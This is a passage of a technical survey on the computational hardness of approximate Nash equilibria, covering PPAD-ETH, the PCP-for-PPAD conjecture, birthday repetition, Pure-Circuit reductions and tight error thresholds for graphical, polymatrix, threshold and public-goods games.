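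### Stopping a constant error from spreading

Rubinstein's reduction follows the older route from End-of-Line through a fixed-point problem and a generalized circuit to a game, but every step must tolerate errors that do not shrink as the instance grows. In the fixed-point problem, the paths of the End-of-Line graph run along the edges of a high-dimensional cube, whose corners are strings of zeros and ones. An error of 0.1 in every coordinate does not change which corner a point is close to. Except near the ends of paths, the function in this problem moves every point by at least a constant amount in some coordinate, so any point it moves by less than this leads to a solution.

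The circuit causes a different problem. A value in the circuit may feed thousands of gates, but a player with three neighbours can pass her value on to only one or two others. Daskalakis and colleagues had distributed values through a tree of copying gates, each of which adds an error of up to ε. If 1,000 gates need the value, the tree has ten levels, and at ε = 0.05 the copies can be wrong by 0.5. Babichenko and colleagues describe how Rubinstein avoids this:

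1. Comparison gates turn the value into a row of about 1/ε bits. At a precision of 0.1, the value 0.37 becomes 1110000000, because it is larger than 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but not larger than 0.4.
2. Trees of NOT gates copy each bit. If the input of a NOT gate is within ε of 0 or 1, its output is within ε of the opposite value, so errors do not add up along the tree. An even number of levels restores the original bit.
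3. At the end of each branch, further gates multiply the bits by 0.1 and add them up, which gives 0.3.

The last step sums about 1/ε numbers, each with its own error, so the gates must be accurate to about ε² for the sum to be accurate to about ε. The number of new gates is proportional to the number of connections in the circuit. As *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) explains, the whole reduction is therefore quasilinear, which means that an End-of-Line instance of size n becomes a game with n players, up to a power of log n.

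### PPAD-ETH and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

The size of the game matters when the assumption is about exact running times. Babichenko and colleagues originally stated PPAD-ETH for End-of-Line graphs whose nodes have n-bit names and whose circuits have about n gates. Under this assumption, finding another end of a path takes at least 2^(n/polylog n) steps, where polylog n stands for some power of log n. Since Rubinstein's reduction is quasilinear, PPAD-ETH implies that finding an ε-NE in a polymatrix game with m players takes at least 2^(m/polylog m) steps.

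To obtain a two-player game, Babichenko and colleagues let each of two players control half of the players in such a polymatrix game. A controlling player's regret is then an average over the players she controls. If one in a thousand of them plays very badly, the average barely changes. A small error in the two-player game therefore guarantees only a weak approximate equilibrium of the polymatrix game, and Rubinstein's 2015 theorem does not cover weak approximate equilibria.

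Babichenko and colleagues conjectured that weak approximate equilibria are also hard to find. According to their PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, for some constants ε and δ, there is a quasilinear reduction from End-of-Line to the problem of satisfying all but a fraction δ of the gates in a generalized circuit, each up to an error of ε. They proved that, in terms of running time, the conjecture is equivalent to the hardness of finding weak approximate equilibria in polymatrix games with two actions and three neighbours per player.

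The name refers to probabilistically checkable proofs, which a checker can test by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. Every problem in NP has such proofs by the PCP theorem, and the conjecture would give PPAD something similar. If an assignment violates more than 1 per cent of the gates, checking 300 random gates reveals a violation with a probability of about 95 per cent, however large the circuit. An assignment that violates only one gate would almost always pass this test, but under the conjecture it would be just as hard to find as one that violates none.

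Later papers often use a weaker version. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), for example, requires only that the problem be PPAD-hard. An ordinary polynomial-time reduction is enough to prove PPAD-hardness, but not the two-player bound. If the reduction squared the size of the instance, the resulting two-player game would have about 2^n actions, and a lower bound of 2^n steps would not rule out an algorithm that runs in time linear in the number of actions.

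The fraction δ also has to be small. An algorithm can choose which gates to violate, and if it can violate enough of them to break the circuit's loops into small separate parts, it can solve each part on its own. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos used this idea to find explicit values of δ above which several versions of the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

### Birthday repetition

Babichenko and colleagues used a technique called birthday repetition to derive the two-player bound from their conjecture. They start from a polymatrix game with m small players on each side of a bipartite graph, where every small player has two actions and three neighbours on the other side. In the resulting two-player game, Alice controls the small players on the left and Bob controls those on the right.

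1. Divide each side into about √m blocks of about √m small players.
2. Alice's action consists of one of her blocks and an action for every small player in it. Bob's actions have the same form.
3. Alice and Bob earn what their small players would earn on the edges between the two chosen blocks.

With m = 10,000, each side has 100 blocks of 100 small players. There are 30,000 edges and 10,000 pairs of blocks, so a pair of blocks shares three edges on average. The name comes from the birthday paradox: in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday because the group contains 253 pairs. Similarly, two blocks of 100 contain 10,000 pairs of small players, enough to expect a few edges even though each small player has only three neighbours among the 10,000 on the other side. Babichenko and colleagues show how to choose the blocks so that no two share more than 18 edges, which keeps the payoffs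 bounded.

Alice might prefer to play only a few convenient blocks. To prevent this, the players also play two guessing games based on a construction by Ingo Althöfer. In each, one player names half of the opponent's blocks and wins if the opponent's chosen block is among them. If Alice played some blocks more often than others, Bob could name those and win more than half the time. The payoffs of the main game are multiplied by a small constant λ, so neither player can gain enough there to justify losing the guessing games. Both players must therefore choose their blocks almost uniformly.

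An approximate equilibrium between Alice and Bob now gives every small player a strategy, which is to play each action with the probability that her controller chooses it for her when playing her block. Alice may correlate the actions within a block, but this makes no difference because the payoffs are sums over edges, and each edge involves only one small player from each side.

If both players choose their blocks exactly uniformly, every pair of blocks has probability 1/m. After scaling, Alice's expected payoff in the main game is λ/18 times the average payoff of her small players. She can improve the actions of all her small players at once without changing how often she plays each block, so her regret is at least λ/18 times their average regret. If more than a fraction δ of them had a regret above ε, hers would be above λεδ/18. Any equilibrium with an error below this constant therefore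 gives a weak approximate equilibrium of the polymatrix game. The full proof also allows for small deviations from uniform choice.

In the example with m = 10,000, there are 100 · 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose a block and actions, and naming half of the opponent's blocks multiplies this by about 10²⁹. In general, the number N of actions is 2^√m, up to a constant factor in the exponent. A lower bound of 2^m steps for the polymatrix game therefore gives a lower bound of about N^(log N) steps for the two-player game, which matches the running time of the small-support algorithm.

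### Codes in place of the conjecture

In 2016 Rubinstein proved almost the same bound from PPAD-ETH alone. When only the average error is small, a few coordinates of a point can be completely wrong, and the proof has to handle this difficulty without the conjecture that was meant to deal with it. Such errors would make the fixed-point problem from 2015 unusable, because changing one coordinate there leads from one corner of the cube to another.

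Rubinstein therefore represents each node of the End-of-Line graph by a codeword from an error-correcting code. For example, a code can assign a 1,000-bit codeword to every 100-bit name so that any two codewords differ in at least 300 places. The correct codeword is then still the closest one even if up to 149 bits are wrong.

The code also keeps the paths apart. The function has to move points by a constant distance, averaged over all coordinates, without changing direction abruptly, so different paths need a constant distance between them. Two corners of the cube that differ in one of n bits have an average squared distance of 1/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The codewords above have an average squared distance of at least 0.3, and suitable codes guarantee a constant distance at every length.

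A step from node u to node v becomes a curve through points that contain two codewords, one for the current node and one for the next. Both codewords start as the encoding of u. The second changes gradually into the encoding of v, and then the first does the same. At least one of the two is intact at every point of the curve, so the function can always determine which edge the curve belongs to.

The small players must also compute the function jointly, although each sees only part of the point and some may be wrong. Rubinstein solved this problem with techniques from the theory of probabilistically checkable proofs, which no earlier reduction between two problems in PPAD had used. The intermediate polymatrix game has only about √n players, but each has about 2^√n actions, enough to hold and check a long piece of the encoding. Merging these players into two produces a game with about 2^√n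 actions, as in birthday repetition.

As Deng and colleagues state the result, assuming PPAD-ETH for deterministic algorithms, there is a constant γ such that no deterministic algorithm finds a γ-NE of every two-player game with N actions in time N^((log N)^(1−ξ)), for any fixed ξ > 0.

### A threshold of unknown size

Under PPAD-ETH, two-player games must therefore have an inapproximability threshold, somewhere between γ and the 0.30954 of Li and Li's algorithm.

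Nobody has calculated γ, but it must be extremely small. The route through birthday repetition shows how much the reductions lose. Suppose it were hard to satisfy 90 per cent of the gates in a generalized circuit up to an error of 0.1, and ignore all unspecified constant factors:

| Step | Permitted error | Permitted fraction of failures |
|---|---|---|
| generalized circuit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| circuit in which each value feeds at most two gates | 0.01 | 0.01 |
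| polymatrix game | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| two-player game | about 2 · 10⁻¹² | none |

The error falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 because the gadgets need an ε-WSNE, and obtaining one from an ε-NE requires squaring the error again. In the last step, λ is about the square of the permitted fraction of failures, and adding the payoffs of three games contributes a further factor of 3. Better gadgets could raise the error by several orders of magnitude, but proving hardness at an error of 0.1 or even 0.01 would probably need a different kind of reduction.

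### Errors that shrink as the game grows

The small-support algorithm runs in time about N^((log N)/ε²). As ε tends to zero, birthday repetition gives a lower bound that does not match this. With blocks of k small players, two blocks share about k²/m edges on average. If k is much smaller than √m, most pairs of blocks share no edge, and the payoffs of the main game shrink to about k²/m of their original size. An ε-NE then contains useful information only if ε is below about k²/m, so k must be at least about √(εm). The game has N ≈ 2^k actions, so m is about (log N)²/ε and the lower bound is only N^((log N)/ε).

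Golowich closed this gap in September 2026 by using blocks of unequal size. GPT-5.6 helped to generate the paper's results. Alice's side has t blocks of h small players and Bob's side has h blocks of t small players, where t is much smaller than h and th is about m. Two blocks still share a few edges on average. Bob's actions are easy to describe because his blocks are small. Alice's actions would normally require choosing among 2^h combinations, which is far too many.

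Golowich therefore allows Alice only a small selection of these combinations. If we call the two actions of a small player +1 and −1, her mixed strategy corresponds to a number between −1 and 1. For a block of four, the Hadamard code selects eight of the sixteen combinations, namely

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1)

and their negatives. By mixing these, Alice can produce every combination of averages between −1/2 and 1/2. For example, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2) is the average of the first three vectors and the negative of the fourth. For a block of 1,024, the code needs only 2,048 combinations out of 2¹⁰²⁴, but the averages that Alice is sure to be able to produce lie between −1/32 and 1/32.

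To balance these effects, we can split each of Alice's blocks into t parts and choose a Hadamard vector for each part. The averages then range up to about √(t/h), which equals t/√m, and the number of actions is about 2^t, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The payoffs shrink by the same factor t/√m, so t must be at least about ε√m. This makes m about (log N)²/ε², and the lower bound becomes N^((log N)/ε²).

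For m = 10¹⁰ and ε = 0.0001, equal blocks would contain 1,000 small players each, and describing an action would take more than 1,000 bits. With t = 10, Alice has 10 blocks of a billion small players each, and describing one of her actions takes about 280 bits. An additional game lowers her payoff if her averages leave the permitted range.

Golowich rules out running times of N^(((log N)/ε²)^(1−c)) for every constant c > 0, when ε tends to zero but stays well above 1/√N. This range is almost as large as possible, because for smaller errors trying all supports is faster than the sampling algorithm. The theorem assumes both PPAD-ETH and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, since the reduction starts from weak approximate equilibria of polymatrix games.

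### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture becomes a theorem

An OpenAI preprint dated 25 September 2026, *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture*, proves the conjecture in its original form, with a quasilinear reduction. It is part of a collection of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI began releasing in October. Xie (2026) reports in *What the Machine Invented* that the first release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems.

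For two-player games at constant error, the proof gives a second way to derive the bound in Rubinstein's 2016 theorem, though it does not improve it, because birthday repetition now also requires only PPAD-ETH. The proof strengthens Golowich's theorem more, by removing the need for an additional conjecture. Finding a weak approximate equilibrium in polymatrix games with two actions and three neighbours per player is now PPAD-hard for some constants ε and δ. Finding a multiplicative version of ε-NE in two-player games is also now PPAD-hard, a result that Babichenko and colleagues had derived from the conjecture. Daskalakis's earlier result covered only the well-supported version.

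Some hardness results about markets had also relied on the conjecture. In April 2026 Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues used it for Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for divisible goods. They showed that it is PPAD-hard to find prices and an allocation that give every buyer a bundle within some constant factor of the best she can afford. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) proves constant-error hardness for a related type of market, assuming only the polynomial-time version of the conjecture.

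### After the exponential time hypothesis

Impagliazzo and Paturi formulated the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with at most three variables per clause, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c above 0. Two preprints refuted it in October 2026: OpenAI's *The exponential time hypothesis is false* and *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT* by Anthropic's model Claude.

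The savings are very small. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reports that Claude's algorithm takes 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, and estimates that no algorithm of this type improves on older ones for formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. A computer-checked version of OpenAI's result covers a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

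Faster algorithms for SAT could in principle refute PPAD-ETH too. We can express an End-of-Line instance as a formula of about the same size, with variables for the name of a node and for the output of every gate used to check whether that node is the end of a path. A SAT algorithm that took 2^(n^0.9) steps would therefore solve End-of-Line faster than PPAD-ETH allows. The new algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which is consistent with PPAD-ETH, but a stricter version that required 2^(cn) steps for circuits with n gates would now be false.

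For SAT itself, researchers can fall back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines it as the claim that no deterministic algorithm can decide in time 2^(L^(1−c)) whether an L-bit formula is satisfiable, for any fixed c between 0 and 1. By the translation above, PPAD-ETH implies this hypothesis. The converse is unknown, because End-of-Line may be much easier than SAT. Brunner and colleagues proved that the Satisfiability Hypothesis is equivalent to a weaker form of ETH, which rules out 3-SAT algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−c)) steps.

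The following table lists the assumptions behind the main results. "PPAD is hard" means that some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm.

| Task that the result shows to be hard | Original assumption | Assumption since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-NE in polymatrix games, small constant ε | PPAD is hard | PPAD is hard |
| weak approximate equilibria in polymatrix games | PPAD is hard, PCP for PPAD | PPAD is hard |
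| ε-NE for two players, small constant ε | PPAD-ETH | PPAD-ETH |
| ε-NE for two players, ε tending to zero | PPAD-ETH, PCP for PPAD | PPAD-ETH |
| ε-NE for two players with nearly the highest total payoff | ETH | Satisfiability Hypothesis |
| estimating the value of a free game | ETH | Satisfiability Hypothesis |

Golowich's paper also contains the most precise bound for free games. The paper assumes ETH, but the reduction only requires that certain constraint problems with m variables cannot be solved in time 2^(m^(1−c)), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis is enough for this.

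A weaker assumption could also replace PPAD-ETH if the aim is only to rule out polynomial-time algorithms. Babichenko and colleagues observed that birthday repetition still works if the underlying problem takes 2^(n^α) steps for some α above 1/2. With N = 2^√n, this is N^((log N)^(2α−1)), which grows faster than any polynomial in N. If the fastest algorithm for End-of-Line took 2^(n^0.9) steps, PPAD-ETH would be false, but finding an ε-NE for two players at a small constant error would still take about N^((log N)^0.8) steps.

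## Since 2022: exact thresholds in graphical and polymatrix games

Rubinstein's theorem on polymatrix games, which first appeared in the preprint *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014), gives no value for the constant ε at which the problem is hard, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for finding a 0.001-NE. In 2022 Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos introduced Pure-Circuit, a problem that provides a simpler starting point for such hardness proofs. Reductions from Pure-Circuit give explicit constants, and for several classes of games a simple algorithm achieves exactly the error below which the problem is hard.

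### A circuit with undetermined values

A Pure-Circuit instance is a circuit of logical gates that may contain loops. With only the values 0 and 1, some circuits would have no consistent assignment. In a ring of three NOT gates, for example, each value would have to equal its own opposite. Pure-Circuit therefore adds a third value, ⊥, meaning "undetermined". A NOT gate with input ⊥ may output anything.

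With ordinary gates alone this would make the problem trivial, because assigning ⊥ to every node would satisfy them all. *Pure-Circuit* adds a PURIFY gate, which has one input and two outputs. Together with NOR, it is enough to make the problem PPAD-complete:

| Gate | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 1 |
| NOR | at least one input is 1 | 0 |
| NOR | anything else | anything |
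| PURIFY | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| PURIFY | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| PURIFY | ⊥ | at least one output is 0 or 1 |

Suppose a PURIFY gate turns u into v and w, and a NOR gate computes u from v and w. If u were 0, then v and w would both be 0, and the NOR gate would set u to 1. If u were 1, then v and w would both be 1, and the NOR gate would set u to 0. So u must be ⊥, which means at least one of v and w is 0 or 1. Neither can be 1, because the NOR gate would then set u to 0, so one of them is 0 and the other is ⊥.

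Every instance has a solution by Brouwer's theorem. We can replace ⊥ by the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, let NOR compute 1 minus the larger input, and let PURIFY turn x into max{0, 2x − 1} and min{1, 2x}. These functions are continuous, so the circuit has a fixed point. In the example, the fixed point is u = 1/3, and the PURIFY gate outputs 0 and 2/3.

The NOR gate must output 0 if either input is 1, even if the other is ⊥. *Pure-Circuit* shows that the problem becomes easy without this requirement. It also becomes easy without PURIFY gates or without gates that negate. If no gate negates, assigning 1 to every node is a solution.

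### From a grid to a circuit

The hardness proof starts from a fixed-point problem on a grid with N dimensions and M points along each side. For each coordinate of a grid point, a Boolean circuit outputs a plus if the function whose fixed point is sought would raise that coordinate and a minus if it would lower it. The sign is always plus at the lower end of a coordinate and minus at the upper end. The task is to find points that differ by at most 1 in each coordinate and together have both signs for every coordinate. This is PPAD-hard even when M is small enough to write each coordinate as M bits, with the number of ones as its value.

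The reduction builds a circuit that evaluates the signs at a point and uses them to set the point's own coordinates. For N = 2 and M = 10 it works as follows:

1. Trees of PURIFY gates make 600 copies of each of the 20 bits. A definite value passes unchanged to everything below it in the tree, and each gate has at most one undetermined output, so at most one copy of each bit is undetermined. At least 580 copies of the point are therefore entirely definite.
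2. A separate copy of the Boolean circuit computes the signs for each copy of the point, with 1 for plus and 0 for minus. At least 580 of the results are correct.
3. For each coordinate, a network of AND and OR gates sorts the 600 results. The zeros come first and the ones last, with at most 20 unreliable values in between.
4. Every 40th entry of the sorted list, up to the 400th, becomes one of the coordinate's ten bits. At most one of these entries can come from the unreliable block.

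Each coordinate therefore has at most one undetermined bit, so the definite copies of the point differ by at most 1 in each coordinate. They must also include both signs in every coordinate. If they all had a plus in some coordinate, all ten of its bits would be 1, and the coordinate would be at its upper end, where the sign is minus.

This proof contains no ε, so only the later reduction from gates to a game loses accuracy. Reductions that go through intermediate problems lose much more. *Pure-Circuit* proves that finding an ε-WSNE in polymatrix games is hard for every ε below 1/3, while a reduction through generalized circuits would have given a threshold of only 0.05.

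### One player per node

In *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (2022), Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues turn each node of the circuit into a player with two actions, "zero" and "one". For ε-WSNE, a node takes the value of its player's action if she always chooses the same one, and the value ⊥ if she randomises. Each player's payoffs depend only on the players at the inputs of the gate that produces her node, so we can check each gate separately.

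The output player of a NOT gate earns 1 if her action differs from the input player's and 0 otherwise. If the input player always plays zero, the output player earns 0 from playing zero and 1 from playing one, so in an ε-WSNE with ε below 1 she must always play one. An AND gate works the same way.

For a PURIFY gate with input u and outputs v and w, the reduction adds d helper players, who each earn 1 for copying u. Player v earns 1 for playing one if all helpers play one; otherwise, it earns 1 for playing zero. Player w earns 1 for playing zero if all helpers play zero; otherwise, it earns 1 for playing one. If u plays one action with certainty, the helpers copy it, and v and w play it too.

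If u randomises, the helpers may randomise in any way. Let pᵢ be the probability that helper i plays one, P the probability that all d helpers play one, and Q the probability that they all play zero. Then PQ is the product of the d terms pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), each at most 1/4, so PQ is at most 4^(−d) and at least one of P and Q is at most 2^(−d). If P is at most 2^(−d), v gets a payoff of at least 1 − 2^(−d) from playing zero and at most 2^(−d) from playing one. With ten helpers, these payoffs differ by more than 0.998, so v must always play zero in any 0.998-WSNE. Similarly, if Q is at most 2^(−d), w must always play one.

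Adding more helpers brings the bound as close to 1 as we like, so finding an ε-WSNE is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1. Every profile is a 1-WSNE, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant better than this trivial one unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

If at most d other players affect each player's payoffs, the threshold drops to 1 − 2/(2^d + 1), which is 0.6 for d = 2 and about 0.78 for d = 3. The algorithm looks for a player with an action that is within this error of her best response whatever the others do, fixes that action, and repeats. When no such player is left, the remaining players toss fair coins. For d = 2, each of these players faces four combinations of her neighbours' actions. Either of her actions can be better than the other by at most 1 at three of these, and must be worse by more than 0.6 at the fourth, or the algorithm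 would have fixed it. On average it is better by less than (3 − 0.6)/4 = 0.6, so she may use both actions. A small change to the payoffs of v and w gives hardness for every smaller error.

### Majorities and the threshold of one half

In the weaker ε-NE, a player can choose a bad action quite often, so a single player cannot reliably represent a bit. Deligkas and colleagues therefore represent each node with a group of players. The node has value 1 if every member plays one with probability noticeably above 1/2, and value 0 if every member plays zero with probability noticeably above 1/2.

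Suppose the permitted error is 0.4. Each group then has about 8,600 members, and each member must play the group's value with probability at least 0.533. At a NOT gate, each output player earns 1 for playing the opposite of the input group's majority. This majority is wrong with probability below 0.033, so the correct action has an expected payoff of at least 0.967 and the incorrect one at most 0.033. If a player chose the incorrect action with probability above 0.43, her regret would exceed 0.4. She therefore plays the correct action with probability at least 0.57, which is above the required 0.533.

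At a PURIFY gate, the players in v's group earn 1 for playing one if more than 48.3 per cent of the input group play one, and otherwise earn 1 for playing zero. For w's group, the cutoff is 51.7 per cent. An expected share of at least 50 per cent is clearly above v's cutoff, and a share of at most 50 per cent is clearly below w's, so at least one of the two output groups has a definite value.

For an error of 1/2 − η, groups of about 18 ln(12/η)/η² players are enough, so the problem is PPAD-hard for every constant below 1/2. At 1/2, a player whose actions are worth 0 and 1 may toss a fair coin, so the player's choice no longer carries a signal. If every player tosses a fair coin, the result is a 1/2-approximate equilibrium, so 1/2 is the exact threshold. Deligkas and colleagues conjecture that it is also the threshold for games with more actions.

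The hard games close to this threshold are very large. At an error of 0.4, the full payoff table of a single player at a NOT gate has more than 2^8600 entries. This number does not grow with the circuit, so the reduction is still polynomial, but it implies little about games in which each player has only a few neighbours.

### Polymatrix games

In a polymatrix game, a player's total payoff is the sum of her payoffs from each neighbour, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. She therefore cannot earn a reward that depends on all her helpers playing 1 together. This makes the PURIFY gate harder to build, and the threshold for ε-WSNE in two-action games falls from 1 in general graphical games to 1/3.

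In the reduction, v earns 1/3 if she and u both play zero and 1 if they both play one. For w these two rewards are swapped. The following table gives the value of each action, depending on how often u plays one:

| Probability that u plays one | v: zero, one | w: zero, one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/6, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/6 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1/3 |

If u plays 1 at least half the time, v gains at least 1/3 by playing 1 instead of 0. If u plays 1 at most half the time, w gains at least 1/3 by playing 0 instead of 1. So for ε below 1/3, at least one of v and w always has a definite action. The result holds even if no player has more than three neighbours.

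The matching algorithm again fixes a player's action if it is always within 1/3 of the best, and has the remaining players toss fair coins. For a remaining player, the advantage of action zero over action one is a linear function of her neighbours' probabilities. It is below −1/3 for some combination of their actions and at most 1 if they all switch. When the neighbours toss fair coins, the advantage is the average of these two values, so it is at most 1/3. By symmetry, it is also at least −1/3.

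For ε-NE there is still a gap. *Pure-Circuit* proves hardness for every ε below 2√73 − 17, or about 0.088. Its reduction uses chains of NOT gates to strengthen weak signals. If a player's two actions differ in value by γ, she plays the worse one with probability at most ε/γ in an ε-NE. The actions of the next player in the chain then differ by at least 1 − 2ε/γ. At ε = 0.08, a difference of 0.3 grows to at least 0.47, 0.66, 0.76 and 0.79 over four gates. Any difference above 0.2 grows towards 0.8, and the AND gate in the reduction produces a difference of about 0.24. Above ε = 1/8 this bound no longer guarantees growth, but the argument already fails at 0.088 because of the AND gate.

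The best algorithm for any number of actions, which Deligkas, Fearnley, Savani and Spirakis published in 2017, guarantees 1/2 + δ for every δ > 0. Like the descent of Tsaknakis and Spirakis for two players, it gradually lowers the largest regret. A short calculation shows why this need not stop above 1/2. Suppose the largest regret is g and every player moves a fraction t of her probability to a best response. Because payoffs are additive, a player's new regret is at most a weighted average over three cases:

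- She and the others play their old strategies. This has weight (1 − t)², and her regret is at most g.
- She plays her best response against the others' old strategies. This has weight t(1 − t), and her regret is 0.
- The others play their new actions. This has weight t, and her regret is at most 1.

The new regret is therefore at most (1 − t)²g + t. For g = 0.6 and t = 0.1, this bound is 0.586. Whenever g is above 1/2, a small enough positive t makes the bound less than g.

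In October 2026, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos published an algorithm that guarantees 0.191 when each player has two actions. The previous record was 1/5, which Melissourgos presented in a 2023 tutorial. In the new algorithm, each player plays her first action with probability 0.191, 0.5 or 0.809. All players start undecided. A player becomes decided once one of her actions is best whatever probabilities between 0.191 and 0.809 the undecided players use, and she then plays her other action with probability 0.191. Her regret is at most 0.191, because no action can be better than another by more than 1.

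Players who are still undecided at the end toss fair coins. Let c be the resulting difference in value between an undecided player's two actions, and let s be the most this difference could move from c in either direction if the undecided players could use any probabilities. The difference always lies between −1 and 1, so s is at most 1 − |c|. Limiting the probabilities to the range from 0.191 to 0.809 reduces the largest possible move to 0.618s. Because the player is undecided, the difference can still take either sign within that range, so |c| is at most 0.618(1 − |c|). This gives |c| ≤ 0.382. Her regret is |c|/2, which is again at most 0.191. If decided players always chose their best action, the same argument would give only a bound of 1/4.

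### Threshold games, public goods and markets

In a threshold game, each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, she must choose at least 1 − ε if the numbers of her in-neighbours (the players who affect her) add up to less than 1/2 − ε, and at most ε if they add up to more than 1/2 + ε. Papadimitriou and Peng introduced these games as an intermediate step in hardness proofs. *Pure-Circuit* shows that the inapproximability threshold for these games is exactly 1/6.

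At ε = 1/6, every player with two or more in-neighbours can choose 1/6. Nobody chooses less than 1/6, so the numbers chosen by such a player's in-neighbours add up to at least 1/3, which is 1/2 − ε, and she never has to choose a high number. The other players have at most one in-neighbour each. Those who form a loop choose 1/2, and the rest can then choose one after another.

A PURIFY gate can be built when ε is below 1/6. An even number of NOT steps leads from u through a player b to the output w. Another player, c, has both u and b as in-neighbours, and the output v is the opposite of c. If w is undetermined, u and b must both be within ε of 1/2. Their sum is then at least 1 − 2ε, which exceeds 1/2 + ε exactly when ε is below 1/6, so c must be close to 0 and v is close to 1.

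Papadimitriou and Peng used threshold games to study public goods, such as clean air, that benefit a producer's neighbours as well as the producer. Each player decides whether to produce the good at a price p between 0 and 1, and receives a benefit of 1 if she or any of her in-neighbours produces it. For p = 1/2, the reduction through threshold games gives hardness only for ε below 1/48. In *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games*, Do Dinh and Hollender (2024) reduced directly from Pure-Circuit to prove that finding an ε-WSNE is hard for every ε below the smaller of p and 1 − p. This threshold is exact, because no player can gain more than p by switching when everyone produces, or more than 1 − p when nobody does.

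The number of in-neighbours matters here too. For p = 1/2 and ε = 0.4, the reduction of Do Dinh and Hollender needs a player with 23 in-neighbours, and this number grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2. They asked whether algorithms could do better if the number is bounded, and Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos showed that they can. When each player has at most two in-neighbours and p = 1/2, their algorithm reaches an error of about 0.118. Undecided players refrain from producing with probability 0.618, so the chance that none of an undecided player's in-neighbours produces is either 0.618 or its square, 0.382. Both values are within about 0.118 of the price, 1/2.

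Reductions from Pure-Circuit also work for markets and auctions. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (2026) reduces Pure-Circuit to finding approximate market equilibria. *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) reduces it to finding approximate equilibria when bidders with limited budgets lower their bids or skip some auctions. The auction reduction uses a version of PURIFY that also negates its input. Such variants are useful because authors can choose the gates that are easiest to simulate in their setting.

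The table lists lower and upper bounds for games. The problem is PPAD-hard when ε is below the lower bound, and polynomial-time algorithms guarantee an error no larger than the upper bound.

| Game | Measure | Lower bound | Upper bound | Tight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| graphical, two actions | ε-NE | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |
| graphical, two actions | ε-WSNE | 1 | 1 (trivial) | yes |
| graphical, two actions, at most d ≥ 2 in-neighbours | ε-WSNE | 1 − 2/(2^d + 1) | 1 − 2/(2^d + 1) | yes |
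| polymatrix, two actions | ε-WSNE | 1/3 | 1/3 | yes |
| polymatrix, any number of actions | ε-WSNE | 1/3 | 1 (trivial) | no |
| polymatrix, two actions | ε-NE | 0.088 | 0.191 | no |
| polymatrix, any number of actions | ε-NE | 0.088 | 1/2 + δ | no |
| threshold games | ε-approximate equilibrium | 1/6 | 1/6 | yes |
| public goods, price p | ε-WSNE | smaller of p and 1 − p | smaller of p and 1 − p | yes |
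| public goods, any price | ε-NE | open | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 | no |

Most of the tight rows concern ε-WSNE. For ε-NE, a reduction has to spend part of its accuracy on correcting the players' mistakes.

### Why two-player games still lack an explicit constant

Proving hardness of ε-NE in bimatrix games for an explicit constant ε would almost certainly require a reduction of more than polynomial size, such as birthday repetition, because of the sampling algorithm of Lipton and colleagues. Birthday repetition controls only the small players' average regret, so the reduction would have to start from a version of Pure-Circuit that remains hard when an assignment may violate a fraction δ of the gates.

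*Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that this version is PPAD-hard for some δ > 0 if and only if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds in its polynomial-time form. OpenAI's announced proof of the conjecture would therefore imply that such a δ exists, but according to Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, finding an explicit value is still a major open problem.

They also show that δ cannot be large, since the problem is easy for every δ above 1/8 if every node is an input to exactly one gate. A PURIFY gate turns one signal into two and a two-input gate turns two into one, so such a circuit has equally many of each, and at most half of all gates have two inputs. Violating a quarter as many gates as there are two-input gates, plus a negligible fraction of the rest, is enough to break the circuit into small parts. The same method applies to polymatrix games with a fixed number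 of actions and at most two in-neighbours per player, where it finds a profile in which nearly three quarters or more of the players have zero regret.

Even a reduction that started from a δ just below 1/8 would lose much of its accuracy when it merged the small players into two. *Pure-Circuit* does give an explicit constant for two players, but for a multiplicative version of ε-WSNE, to which the sampling algorithm does not apply. It shows that finding such an equilibrium in a bimatrix game with non-negative payoffs is PPAD-complete for every ε up to 1/57.

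## 2007 to 2026: guaranteed error as the number of players grows

Games with a fixed number of players, such as three or ten, fall between two-player games and large networks. They are given by their full payoff tables, which contain k·N^k payoffs for k players with N actions each. This size is polynomial in N for every fixed k. The small-support search of Lipton and colleagues finds an ε-NE of such a game in quasi-polynomial time for every fixed ε. The error that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee gets worse with each added player.

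### Adding one player at a time

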